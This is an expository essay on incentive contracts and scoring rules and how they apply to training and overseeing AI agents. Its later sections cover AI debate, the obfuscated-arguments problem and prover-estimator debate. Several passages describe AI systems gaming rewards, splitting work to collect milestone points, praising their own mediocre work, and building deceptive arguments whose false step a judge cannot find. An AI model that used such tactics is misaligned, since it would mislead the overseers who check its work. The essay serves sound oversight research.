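The teacher can also save time by checking only some of the reviews, but the reviewer's incentive to read falls in proportion. An owner who checks one review in five gives her reviewer a fifth of the incentive that checking every review would.

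### Bonuses and sliding pay

In these models, a worker either takes care over a task or doesn't. A contractor can also be slightly more or less careful, and this affects which payment scheme is best. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies people who compare pairs of responses from a language model. Developers use these comparisons to train such models. In the paper's model, an annotator thinks carefully about some share of the comparisons and answers the rest at random. The company inspects n of the answers.

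The company can pay the annotator a bonus if enough of the inspected answers pass, or pay in proportion to the share that passes. Liu and colleagues measure how far each scheme falls short of what the company could achieve if it saw the annotator's care directly. With n answers inspected, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for proportional pay, and no scheme can make it shrink faster than 1/n. If the company inspects 10,000 answers instead of 100, the shortfall becomes about 14 times smaller with a bonus and 100 times smaller with proportional pay.

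The bonus does worse because it rewards extra care only near the pass mark. The annotator aims slightly above the mark, so bad luck still sometimes costs him the bonus. If he dislikes risk, the company has to pay him more to accept that risk. With proportional pay, one unlucky answer lowers his earnings only slightly.

The ranking reverses if the annotator can choose among only a few levels of care. The company can then set the pass mark well between two levels, and the shortfall from a bonus shrinks exponentially as n grows. Liu and colleagues consider continuously variable care more realistic for annotation, and the same is probably true of software. But their rates describe what happens as the number of inspected answers grows, so they are of little use to an owner with six verdicts.

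Annotation often has no agreed right answer, so Liu and colleagues suggest giving people some of the same comparisons twice and checking whether they answer consistently. This can reveal people who answer at random, but someone who always picks the longer response would pass the check. The paper supports its proofs with simulations based on real preference data, but doesn't test the payment schemes on annotators.

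### Telling the worker the early results

If the owner checks the first three subtasks before the contractor starts on the other three, the result of the check can change how carefully he does those, because care over the payment code is worth more when the data it uses is sound. *Interim Performance Evaluation in Contract Design* (Chen and Chiu, 2011) analyses two-stage jobs of this kind.

Suppose the first half is sound 90% of the time if the contractor takes care and 50% of the time if he doesn't. When the first half is sound, taking care over the second raises the chance of a good migration from 40% to 90%. When the first half is faulty, the chance rises only from 10% to 30%. Taking care over the second half costs him 0.1, so it is worthwhile only if the bonus for a good migration is at least 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, when he learns that the first half is sound, and 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, when he learns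 that it is faulty. If he took care over the first half and hears nothing about the result, a bonus of about 0.21 is enough, because the first half is probably sound.

The larger bonus after bad news also makes a careless first half more attractive, so the owner may have to increase the other bonus to offset this. Without an early check, she pays 0.179 on average whether care over the first half costs the contractor 0.01 or 0.02. With the check, she pays 0.177 on average if it costs him 0.01 and 0.195 if it costs him 0.02.

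Chen and Chiu cite earlier research that found that an employer should keep early results secret if they wouldn't change what she wants the worker to do next. In their own model, there are exceptions, in which good news encourages the worker more than bad news discourages them. An early check is also more likely to be worthwhile if the employer would change the plan in response.

Waiting can also save the owner money. Lukas (2017) proves in *On reporting frequency and intertemporal substitution effects* that a single late report is cheaper than two separate ones when the two halves don't affect each other. Suppose care raises the chance that each half is sound from 50% to 90% and costs the contractor 0.1 per half. Paying for each half separately costs the owner 0.45 on average, but paying only if both are sound costs her 0.29 because, as with the all-or-nothing reward, the same payment motivates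 care over both. This works only if the contractor doesn't find out that the first half has failed, since he would then have nothing to gain from taking care over the second. It is less clear whether a single late report is cheaper when success in the first half makes success in the second harder, as when a salesperson uses up the year's demand early.

The owner has a strong reason to check early anyway. A bad table design can spoil the script, the records and the payment code, and repairing it after three subtasks is much cheaper than after six. Secrecy saves her money only by letting her pay the contractor less, so she should compare that saving with the cost of letting a fault spread.

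### Merging detailed scores into grades

An owner who could record everything about the work might still do better to reward the contractor on a few broad grades. In Li and Yang (2018), *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, an employer can sort performance data into any categories but pays more for finer ones. Finer categories are worth having only if they strengthen the incentive enough to justify the extra cost.

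In the simplest case, from an earlier draft called *Optimal Incentive Contract with Costly and Flexible Monitoring* (2016), a worker is either careful or careless. The best scheme grades each result by how much more likely a careful worker is to produce it than a careless one, and gives the same grade to results with similar ratios.

Suppose a job has six subtasks, and a careful contractor gets each one right 90% of the time while a careless one does so 50% of the time. The careful contractor is 34 times as likely as the careless one to get all six right, 3.8 times as likely to get only one particular subtask wrong, and 0.42 times as likely to get only two particular subtasks wrong. These ratios depend only on how many subtasks are faulty, so the 64 possible sets of verdicts reduce to seven counts. The owner could merge these counts into two grades, a higher one for at least five correct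 subtasks and a lower one for fewer. The careful contractor would get the higher grade 89% of the time and the careless one 11% of the time.

The owner would still need the detailed verdicts to make repairs, so the theory is more useful where she can save on the inspection itself. Li and Yang find that she should spend more on monitoring the tasks that the worker is more tempted to neglect. They also find that, as monitoring becomes more expensive, it can be best to assess several workers as a group, even if their jobs are unrelated.

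### What takes the place of effort in AI training

None of these models describes the training of an AI system, so applying them to it needs some justification. A system in training doesn't get tired or want time off. Training reinforces behaviour that raises the expected reward, however much work that behaviour involves.

But an agent can usually produce only so much text or take only so many actions, and a developer may penalize long attempts. Checking the tests then leaves less room for checking the script, much as attention is limited in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Suppose the agent has room for one more round of checks, which can raise the reliability of the tests from 50% to 56% or that of the script from 90% to 97%. If the reward is the sum of the part scores, the agent does better to check the script, which adds 0.07 to the expected reward instead of 0.06. If the reward depends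 on the whole migration and each of the other subtasks is 90% reliable, it does better to check the tests, which raises the chance of success from about 30% to 33%. Checking the script raises it to 32%.

An agent also has to take care some of the time before training can reinforce it. If the agent hardly ever rehearses the rollback procedure, there will be few episodes in which rehearsing raises the score and can be reinforced.

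The limit on total reward has no direct counterpart in training, where reward costs nothing. The developer has to economise on attempts instead. Suppose all six subtasks are equally reliable and independent, and the algorithm has to detect a small improvement in one of them. With an all-or-nothing reward, it needs about a third more attempts than with the sum of six accurate part scores if each subtask is 90% reliable, and more than ten times as many if each is 50% reliable. The main advantage of all-or-nothing rewards for human workers, that they achieve more with a fixed budget, is therefore much less relevant here.

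Adding up part scores still doesn't reward work that nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom's flat fee doesn't solve this, because a system that always gets the same reward learns nothing from it. The nearest equivalent is to weaken the training, for example by penalising large departures from the model's earlier behaviour. This may preserve some of the care the model already took over the table design, although reward hacking remains possible.

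Risk aversion matters less because standard training maximises the average reward, so the system resembles a worker who doesn't mind risk. For such a worker, the shortfall that Liu and colleagues describe disappears under proportional pay. Noise is harmful because it makes learning slower and less stable.

Early results could affect how carefully an agent does later work, even if it has nothing like morale. Suppose only a perfect migration earns a reward, and the agent's log shows that a check on the first half has failed. Nothing the agent does afterwards can change its score, so training does not reward it for taking care over the rest.

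All this applies to a system trained on the scores. If the shop owner just uses a finished agent, a low score won't make it more careful next time unless the developer trains it on her feedback.

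## When only the worker knows how the job divides

In the payment schemes above, the owner had a list of subtasks before the work began. She may not have one, or hers may be wrong. The contractor might open the old code and find that the migration script divides into three separate pieces, or that two items on her list are one piece of work. If she can't write a correct list herself, she can let him choose which pieces she scores, and try to design the scores so that he chooses well.

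*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) analyses a scheme of this kind. The worker's job consists of subtasks that he must do in order, and only he knows what they are. He can choose to be scored on each subtask, on chunks of consecutive subtasks, or on the whole job. He can also decide as he goes along, so the time the first subtask takes may affect how he groups the rest.

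### Scoring a prediction and a completion time

The scheme involves a manager, a worker and a company that sets their scores. In the billing job, the owner acts as the company, and the contractor is the worker, under a project manager at a software firm. For each unit, the contractor first tells his manager what he knows about how long it will take. The manager then predicts a time, x̂, and the contractor finishes in an actual time, x'. He can't finish faster than his best effort allows, but he can take longer. The manager and the contractor both receive a score that depends on x̂ and x'.

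Bacon and colleagues want the scores to have four properties:

- **Information sharing.** The worker tells the manager everything he knows about the likely time.
- **Reporting the mean.** The manager predicts the average time that their combined information implies, assuming best effort.
- **Best effort.** The worker finishes as soon as he can, whatever the prediction was.
- **Collusion-proofness.** The two of them can't raise their combined score by agreeing to do anything else.

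Simple scoring rules fail. Suppose the contractor scores 2x̂ − x', where x̂ is the number of hours the manager predicts and x' is the number he takes. This rewards him for finishing early. The manager loses points according to the square of her error. If a job takes four hours and she honestly predicts four, he gets 8 − 4 = 4 points and she loses none. If they agree that she will predict eight hours and he will take eight, he gets 16 − 8 = 8 points and she still loses none. Even without such an agreement, he has a reason to hide anything that would lower her prediction.

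The remedy is to make the contractor's score depend on the accuracy of the prediction too. Bacon and colleagues describe all the smooth rules that have the four properties, and use this simple family for the rest of their analysis:

S = f(x') + 2c·x'·x̂ − c·x̂².

Here c is a positive number and f is a function that falls as the actual time grows. To see why honesty pays, let μ be the average time under best effort. The expected score for a prediction x̂ is

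E[f(X)] + 2cμx̂ − cx̂² = E[f(X)] + cμ² − c(x̂ − μ)²,

where X is the uncertain time the work will take. The last term is zero if the prediction equals μ and negative otherwise. An honest prediction therefore earns E[f(X)] + cμ², and this is the most that any prediction can earn, which makes the rule a proper scoring rule.

The middle term, 2c·x'·x̂, grows with the actual time, so a worker who predicted a long time would be rewarded for working slowly unless f falls fast enough to outweigh it. To ensure best effort, f has to fall by at least 2c·x_max for each extra unit of time, where x_max is the longest time a unit can take.

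Suppose each of two subtasks takes either five hours, with probability 0.6, or ten hours. In units of ten hours, the times are 0.5 and 1, the average is 0.7, and the two subtasks together take at most 2. Let c = 1 and f(x') = 4(2 − x'). A contractor who honestly predicts seven hours for one subtask scores 5.69 on average. Predicting nine hours instead lowers this by only 0.04. If he stretches five hours of work to ten, his score falls from 6.21 to 4.91. The rule therefore gives him a much stronger reason to finish quickly than to predict well.

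### Why the worker splits everything if scores can't be negative

Negative scores may lead a contractor who does one job after another to work slowly. If he loses 1 point for doing a job in an hour and 2 points for taking ten hours, he may prefer to take ten, because in the other nine he would only start more jobs that lose him points. Bacon and colleagues therefore consider a fifth property, that the score is never negative. They prove that if their rule has this property, a worker with two independent subtasks always has them scored separately.

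The proof compares the expected scores for honest predictions, with X₁ and X₂ as the times and μ₁ and μ₂ as their averages.

1. Separate scoring earns E[f(X₁)] + cμ₁² + E[f(X₂)] + cμ₂². A single score earns E[f(X₁ + X₂)] + c(μ₁ + μ₂)². The gain from splitting is therefore E[f(X₁) + f(X₂) − f(X₁ + X₂)] − 2cμ₁μ₂.
2. The score must not be negative even when the work takes as long as possible and the prediction was close to zero, so f(x_max) must be at least 0. Since f falls by at least 2c·x_max per unit of time, f(X₁) is at least 2c·x_max·(x_max − X₁).
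3. The whole job takes X₁ longer than the second subtask, so f(X₂) − f(X₁ + X₂) is at least 2c·x_max·X₁.
4. Adding the results of steps 2 and 3 gives 2c·x_max². The gain from splitting is therefore at least 2c(x_max² − μ₁μ₂), which is positive because both averages are below x_max.

In the example, the contractor earns 11.38 on average with two separate scores and 4.36 with a single score. He earns more with two because a score that can't go negative has to start high enough to cover the slowest possible finish, and splitting the job gives him that starting amount twice.

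Bacon and colleagues count this as a negative result because the owner gives out more points when the task is split, but her estimate of the total time is no better. When the subtasks are independent, the time the first one takes doesn't improve the prediction for the second, and the two separate predictions add up to the prediction for the whole.

### Splitting only when early parts predict later ones

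The result changes if individual scores can be negative and the company offsets them with a bonus for finishing the whole job. The bonus is large enough to cover the lowest total that a worker who does his best could receive. He gets it whatever he predicts and however he groups the subtasks, so it doesn't influence those choices. The company must be able to tell a finished job from a finished subtask, or the worker could claim the bonus early.

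With c = 1 and f(x') = C − kx', the rule becomes

S = C − kx' + 2x'x̂ − x̂²,

where C is a fixed amount for each scored unit and k is the price of time. Because the total time is the same however the worker groups the subtasks, k drops out of the comparison. After the first subtask, he can update his prediction for the second. Let V be the variance of that updated prediction, which measures how far it moves, on average, once he knows how long the first subtask took. The second subtask then earns V more than it would without the update, and the gain from splitting is

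C − 2μ₁μ₂ + V.

The worker gains C because he has one more scored unit. He loses 2μ₁μ₂ because the rule rewards the square of the average time, and the square of a sum is larger than the sum of the squares. V is the value of what he learns as he works.

To connect V with correlation, Bacon and colleagues assume that the second subtask takes exactly as long as the first with probability r and is otherwise an independent draw. If each subtask takes time a with probability q and time b otherwise, V is r²q(1 − q)(b − a)². Splitting pays if r is at least

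r* = √[(2μ₁μ₂ − C) / (q(1 − q)(b − a)²)].

In the example, a = 0.5, b = 1 and q = 0.6, so 2μ₁μ₂ is 0.98 and q(1 − q)(b − a)² is 0.06. The table shows how high the correlation must be before the contractor splits the job.

| C | Correlation r at which splitting starts to pay |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | He never splits |
| 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 1.00 | He always splits |

Correlation matters only if C is between 0.92 and 0.98. To choose C in this range, the owner must know the expected times, because the upper limit is twice the product of the two averages. Suppose she sets C at 0.95 because she thinks a subtask takes seven hours on average. If the true average is more than about seven minutes longer, the contractor never splits, even if the first subtask predicts the second perfectly. If it is more than about seven minutes shorter, he always splits, even if the subtasks are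 independent. An owner who doesn't know the expected times will therefore probably set C where the contractor always splits or never does. But the scheme is meant for companies in this position, since the model assumes they don't know how the times are distributed.

Even with a well-chosen C, he gains little by splitting. With C at 0.95 and r at 0.8, splitting raises his expected score by 0.008, about as much as finishing one subtask two minutes sooner would.

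The owner has more room for error if subtasks usually go quickly but occasionally take very long. Suppose nine subtasks in ten take one hour and the other takes ten. The average is 1.9 hours, and correlation matters for any C between about 0 and 0.072. If she sets C at 0.036, correlation still matters even if she misjudged the share of long subtasks, as long as the average is between about 1.3 and 2.9 hours. Programming jobs that are simple until something goes wrong may well follow this pattern.

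### Three subtasks and six policies

Bacon and colleagues also simulated a job with three subtasks. The job is easy or hard with equal probability. In an easy job, each subtask takes time 0.5 with probability p and 1 otherwise, and in a hard job it takes 1 with probability p and 0.5 otherwise. At p = 0.5 the subtasks are independent, and at p = 1 they all take the same time. The researchers assumed that the worker picks whichever of six policies has the highest average score over at least 10,000 runs.

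The scoring rule was S = C − 2x'·x_max + 2x'x̂ − x̂², plus the completion bonus. The paper doesn't specify whether x_max is the same for every unit. The averages below are a reconstruction that assumes C = −1.9 and takes x_max to be the longest time the particular chunk could take: 1 for one subtask, 2 for two and 3 for the whole job.

| Policy | Average score at p = 0.5 | Average score at p = 1 |
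|---|---|---|
| All three separate | 4.64 | 4.76 |
| First alone, then the other two separate if it was quick and together if it was slow | 4.65 | 4.71 |
| First alone, then the other two separate if it was slow and together if it was quick | 4.65 | 4.96 |
| First alone, then the other two together | 4.66 | 4.91 |
| First two together, then the third | 4.66 | 4.73 |
| Whole job | 2.81 | 2.81 |

These values agree with the published graphs. They include a bonus of 13.15, which covers the worst case, in which a whole job is predicted to take 1.5 but takes 3. The same reading reproduces the paper's remark that a different policy determines the bonus when C is below −3.75. If x_max were 3 for every unit, no split would be worthwhile at C = −1.9, which contradicts the graphs.

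According to the paper, the best policy at low p is to take the first subtask alone and then the other two together. When p is near 0.7, it is better to separate the last two if the first was slow. The average number of scored units then rises from 2 to 2.5, so the worker splits more when the first subtask predicts the later ones.

But the reconstruction also suggests that correlation between subtasks explains little of why the worker splits the job. At p = 0.5 he has nothing to learn, yet he scores 1.85 more by having the first subtask scored separately than by having everything scored together, because the rule deducts more for each hour in a larger chunk. Moving from independent subtasks to perfectly correlated ones adds only 0.30 to his best score.

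The researchers then fixed p at 0.8 and raised C from −5 to 1. As C rose, the worker went from taking one score for the whole job to splitting it more and more, until all three subtasks were scored separately. His average score rose too, so finer splits cost the company more. In the reconstruction, he takes one score if C is below −3.78 and three if it is above −1.77. He lets the time of the first subtask decide how he groups the rest only if C is between −1.95 and −1.77. This range is again narrow, and it includes −1.9, the value the researchers used in their other graphs.

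### Limits of the scheme

The scheme rewards speed and good forecasts but doesn't measure quality. Bacon and colleagues assume that a worker can claim a task as complete only if it really is. A contractor paid this way has a reason to skip rehearsing the rollback procedure unless the owner requires a rehearsal before accepting the subtask. The owner would still have to judge each subtask, so the scheme adds to the scoring methods discussed so far but can't replace them.

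They also assume that the worker doesn't mind working at full effort, perhaps because his salary and hopes of promotion already encourage it. The scores then only have to avoid giving him a reason to slow down. This is easier than motivating care over a known list of subtasks, where the schemes had to reward effort that the worker would prefer to avoid.

The work grew out of a scheme at IBM. From 2009, managers recorded each software task's predicted effort and actual completion time on a "Blue Sheet", and the company recognised the workers and managers with the best scores. Bacon and colleagues report that the Blue Sheet scores had none of the four properties. The data showed some evidence of collusion between workers and managers, but much of the data was self-reported, so it was hard to draw firm conclusions. The researchers hoped to pilot a new scoring system, but the paper reports no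 field test of their rule.

They also leave open how to let people revise a prediction as the work goes on. This would be useful if the contractor wanted one score for the whole migration but learned more about its length every day. Three obvious ways of scoring the revisions all fail:

- If the company averages the scores of all his predictions, he can submit many just before he finishes, when he is nearly certain of the time.
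- If it accepts predictions only at fixed intervals, he may work slowly to reach the next interval and submit one more.
- If it weights each prediction by how long it stood, he may linger over the subtasks whose times he can predict best.

### Whether AI agents can predict their own work

The proofs apply to anything that maximises its expected score, so they should hold for an AI agent to the extent that training makes it do this. The result about non-negative scores is more directly useful. Suppose a developer gives an agent one point for each milestone it sets and reaches, and never subtracts any. The agent earns ten times as many points for reaching sixty milestones in a billing migration as for reaching six, so training reinforces fine splitting whether or not the developer learns anything from it.

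No published experiment seems to have tested an AI agent choosing its scored units under a rule like this one. Recent studies have tested some of the rule's assumptions, including whether an agent has useful information about how long its work will take.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three AI agents to forecast how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, including programming, web research and computer use. Each agent then did each task in a separate run without a time limit.

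| Agent | Median forecast (minutes) | Median actual time (minutes) | Typical error | Forecasts that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 | 13 | Factor of 2.6 | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 10 | Factor of 2.9 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 6 | Factor of 3.8 | 83% |

These agents mostly overestimated how long their tasks would take, whereas people usually underestimate. Their forecasts grew roughly in proportion to the length of the task. Sol's were about three times too high for both short and long tasks, so an overseer could improve them considerably by dividing by three. The agents weren't rewarded for accuracy, and the researchers didn't test whether training on a scoring rule would remove the bias.

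Ranking tasks by length can be difficult for AI systems too. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gave language models pairs of tasks in which the more complex-looking task did not necessarily take longer. The models did no better than chance at picking the longer task, and sometimes did worse, which suggests that they were judging by how complex the tasks looked.

An overseer might prefer to score an agent on the number of tokens it uses rather than its running time, which also depends on the speed of the provider's computers. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) asked coding agents to estimate their token use before starting a task. All the models tested had trouble doing this, and making the estimate also used tokens.

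In some cases, an outside program can predict an agent's token use better than the agent can. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, trained a forecasting program on records of earlier runs. It updates its forecast as a run proceeds and doesn't consult a language model. When GPT-5.4 worked on a set of real software problems, the average errors in tokens were:

| When the forecast was made | Outside program | Agent's own forecast |
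|---|---|---|
| Before the work started | 144,000 | 152,000 |
| During the work, for what remained | 80,000 | 126,000 |

The agents were also overconfident. On a set of tasks that the researchers ran repeatedly, GPT-5.4 gave ranges at the start that should have contained the true figure 90% of the time. They contained it only 52.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the program's ranges.

These results weaken the case for paying an AI agent to reveal how long its work will take. Bacon and colleagues' worker has private information about this, whereas a developer usually has the agent's full log and can collect thousands of earlier runs. Average times from those runs would also help the developer choose C. Averaged over four sets of tasks and six models, Ouyang and colleagues' program was 2.2% worse than the best competing method before a run started and 27.8% better during the run. This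 suggests that the early part of a run contains information about the rest, which a split needs to be useful. The agent may still know more than the developer about which subtasks depend on each other, but a forecast of time or tokens reveals this only indirectly.

Best effort is another assumption that needs checking. In a second experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents to work on each task for a full set period. Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time. The researchers read the logs of 49 such runs on practical tasks:

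| What Astra was doing towards the end | Runs |
|---|---|
| Still working on the task | 11 |
| Rechecking earlier work | 24 |
| Waiting, with a sleep command, after it appeared to have finished | 14 |

The agents had no reward for matching the time and were following an instruction, so their waiting isn't evidence that they were trying to deceive anyone. But an agent that can wait like this could also delay finishing to make its own prediction come true. A developer who scored only the accuracy of predictions would reward that delay, as the owner did when the contractor and his manager agreed on eight hours. Bacon and colleagues' rule avoids the problem because finishing earlier always earns more.

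### Agents that set their own milestones

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to divide its own work. At every turn, the agent decides whether to keep its current subgoal or switch to a new one, and then takes an action. To clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, for example, it might set subgoals of finding the cup, cleaning it and putting it away. The reward still depends on the whole task. The subgoals only affect how the training algorithm assigns credit, with each choice of subgoal evaluated by what happens until the agent replaces it.

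With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters succeeded 97.4% of the time on simulated household tasks, 6.6 percentage points more than with the best earlier method. On a simulated shopping site, it succeeded 83.3% of the time, a gain of 8.3 points.

But an agent trained in this way may divide its work too finely. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to a smaller model. By the end of training on the household tasks, the model was dropping a subgoal after a single turn on 55% of all turns, too soon for the subgoal to organise anything. Rewards for each milestone can't explain the excess, because the model received none.

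The researchers added a small penalty when the agent dropped a subgoal after one turn, and another when it kept one for eight turns or more. They applied the penalties only to the decision to keep or switch, so the reward for the task didn't change. On the household tasks, the size of the penalty had these effects:

| Penalty | Tasks completed | Turns on which the agent dropped a one-turn subgoal |
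|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.3% | 55.3% |
| 0.025 | 87.2% | 31.8% |
| 0.05 | 90.1% | 17.6% |
| 0.10 | 91.4% | 7.3% |
| 0.20 | 90.9% | 4.5% |
| 0.40 | 87.5% | 2.2% |

Success was highest at a middle penalty value, where the agent's subgoals lasted about four turns on average. With a larger penalty, the agent presumably kept some subgoals that it should have dropped. The exact peak is uncertain because each value had only three training runs, and their results had a standard deviation of about three points.

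This penalty plays a similar role to C in Bacon and colleagues' rule but is much easier to set. Any value from 0.05 to 0.20 worked about equally well. The researchers used 0.10 unchanged on the shopping site and with a second model, and success rose there too. The likely reason is that the training algorithm converts its estimates of how good each decision was to a standard scale before subtracting the penalty. A penalty of 0.10 therefore means roughly the same in every task, whereas the right C depends on the expected times.

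The comparison is limited because Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues studied how an agent should divide its work to learn from a reward for the whole task, with no separate scores for subgoals. An agent that also earned points for each subgoal would have another reason to split its work.

A developer can reward milestones more safely if something other than the agent decides whether it has reached them. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that use websites in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. A larger model checked the milestones, and the agent received extra reward for progress, but the final goal remained the main objective. The success rate of a 12-billion-parameter model rose from 6.4% to 43.0%. Much of that gain came from training itself, since an earlier method without these milestones reached 38.4% with a different open model.

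The agent can also propose its own milestones for approval before it starts. Anthropic described such an arrangement in an engineering post in March 2026. A planning agent turned a short request into a specification, and a second agent built the application one chunk at a time. Before each chunk, the building agent proposed what it would build and how to verify that it was done. A separate evaluating agent reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed. The evaluator then tested the running application against the agreed criteria and failed the chunk if it fell below the threshold on any criterion.

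In one test, the agents were asked to build a program for making video games. The specification had 16 features in ten chunks, with 27 criteria for the level editor alone. Users could play a game in the finished program, but when a single agent worked from the same request, the game didn't respond to the controls. The arrangement cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent. The post also gives reasons for using a separate evaluator. Agents tended to praise their own work even when it was mediocre. The evaluator was also too lenient at first, and sometimes approved work after finding a real fault in it, but making it strict was easier than making the builder self-critical.

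This is one engineer's account of a few projects, without a controlled comparison of ways to divide the work. The engineer also stopped using chunks when a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, became available. The builder then worked through the whole specification, and the evaluator tested the result once at the end. The engineer found this final check still worthwhile for parts of the job that the builder could barely manage, but unnecessary for work that it already did reliably.

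## Testing a split that the worker supplied

An agent that divides its own work may split it to earn more points. It can also supply a split that misleads the owner about whether the work is sound, since every part may look acceptable even when the conclusion is false.

Suppose the billing agent claims that the new system never loses a sale. In a rehearsal, one sale in 50,000 disappears, so the claim is false. The fault depends on the exact timing of payments, and nobody can reproduce it. The agent still submits an argument of 1,000 steps, each stating that one small piece of the code works correctly. The conclusion depends on every step, and one is false. If the owner checks one step at random, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false one, even if she always recognises a false step when she sees one. For a 95% chance, she would have to check 950 steps.

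A second AI agent acting as reviewer can't narrow the search. It knows from the rehearsal that some step is false, but it is no better than the first agent at finding which one. If it is honest, it will rate each step 99.9% likely to be true.

### Why honest and dishonest arguments look alike

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported tests of *debate*, a method in which two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. One debater breaks its claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks one to attack, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to decide. In the tests, people played all the roles and argued about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't locate. The researchers named this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. As far as they could tell,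 such an argument could be built for every physics question they had studied.

The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is either. Let F be the false conclusion that the system never loses a sale. Let A be a statement that neither side can settle, such as "the payment code handles simultaneous payments correctly". The agent asserts two steps:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

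Exactly one of these two steps is false, step 2 if A is true and step 1 if A is false. (In logic, an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true.) The agent can defend each step with two more, using a new unsettled statement each time, and exactly one of the resulting four is false. After ten rounds it has 1,024 steps, and only one is false.

An honest agent can end up in nearly the same position. Suppose its system really never loses a sale, but the proof also takes 1,000 steps, all of them necessary. A dishonest reviewer insists that there is an error somewhere but admits that it can't say where. In both cases, the owner sees a long argument, an agent that defends it and a reviewer that doubts it but can't identify a fault. Almost every step is true even in the dishonest case, so if she starts out thinking the two cases equally likely and then finds 100 random steps to be true,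 the probability that the argument is false falls only from 50% to 47%.

The honest arguments in the physics debates were long too. Some already had about 30 claims when less than half of the argument had been written out. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to ask.

They also give an example from cryptography. A quick test shows that RSA-2048, a very large number, has factors, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but anyone who could reliably tell which would be able to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that verifying the quick test is much easier than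 finding factors. The physics arguments had no such obvious difference in difficulty.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that if the owner asks for the entire argument in steps that she can check herself, it can be too long for the AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. Barnes and Christiano conclude that an overseer can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search, or if its conclusion is false only when many of its steps are false.

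### How prover-estimator debate works

The main formal reply to the problem, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), relies on robust arguments and no longer requires the opponent to find the false step. The worker is the *prover*, and a second AI system, the *estimator*, only has to give reasonable probabilities. Three new co-authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of the 2025 version.

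The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. The prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
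4. These probabilities imply a new estimate for the claim. If the new estimate differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover earns a reward in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses that amount.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two return to step 2 with the estimate for that subclaim in dispute.
6. When the subclaim is simple enough, the overseer decides whether it is true. The prover gains or loses the difference between her verdict and the estimate, depending on whether it predicted the direction correctly.

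The estimator always receives the opposite of the prover's reward. The stakes grow from round to round, so a late success outweighs earlier losses.

Suppose nine tests each provide evidence that the payment code charges every card once, and all nine results hold up. The prover says the claim is true. It can earn up to 0.25 in the opening draw, 0.5 for an inconsistency and 1 at the end. An estimator that wrongly gives the claim only a 60% chance can then tell the truth about the tests, or lower its estimates for them to match. The prover's average reward depends on how many tests the claim needs:

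| What the estimator does | Claim needs five of the nine tests | Claim needs all nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gives the claim 60%, then tells the truth about the tests | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Gives the claim 60%, then lowers the test estimates to match | 0.37 | 0.19 |

If the claim needs only five of the nine tests to be right, a 40% chance that it is false means a 40% chance that at least five tests are wrong. The estimator then has to lower its probabilities for the tests to an average of 78% or less, and the overseer exposes the lie by judging one of them. If the claim needs all nine, the estimator can spread the same 40% across them and still give each test about 96%, so it does better by lying than by being honest.

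The estimator can also honestly spread its doubt thinly across the steps of the obfuscated argument. For simplicity, this example puts all 1,000 steps in one round. The estimator gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and says that exactly one step is false, with all steps equally likely to be the false one. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gets no reward for inconsistency. Each step has a 99.9% probability of being true. If the prover picks one and says the estimate is too low, it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so its average gain is zero.

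### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem depends on how sensitive the main claim is to errors in the subclaims. Suppose each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, and the changes can occur in any combination. A split is *ρ-stable* if the main claim's answer then changes with probability at most ρ × ε, so a low ρ means the argument is robust.

| Argument | Lowest possible ρ |
|---|---|
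| Needs five of nine tests, and all nine hold up | 1.8 |
| Needs a majority of many studies, and two thirds support it | About 4 |
| Needs all six billing subtasks, and all are sound | 6 |
| Needs a majority of 99 studies, and 50 support it | 50 |
| Needs all of 1,000 steps, and all are true | 1,000 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if a prover can answer every subclaim and has a ρ-stable split, then whatever the estimator does, answering honestly earns the prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds of splitting. They also prove that for every prover, honest or not, some estimator with comparable computing power can limit the prover's average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Against that estimator, a prover that gets half of its questions wrong therefore earns at most about half of what an honest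 prover is guaranteed.

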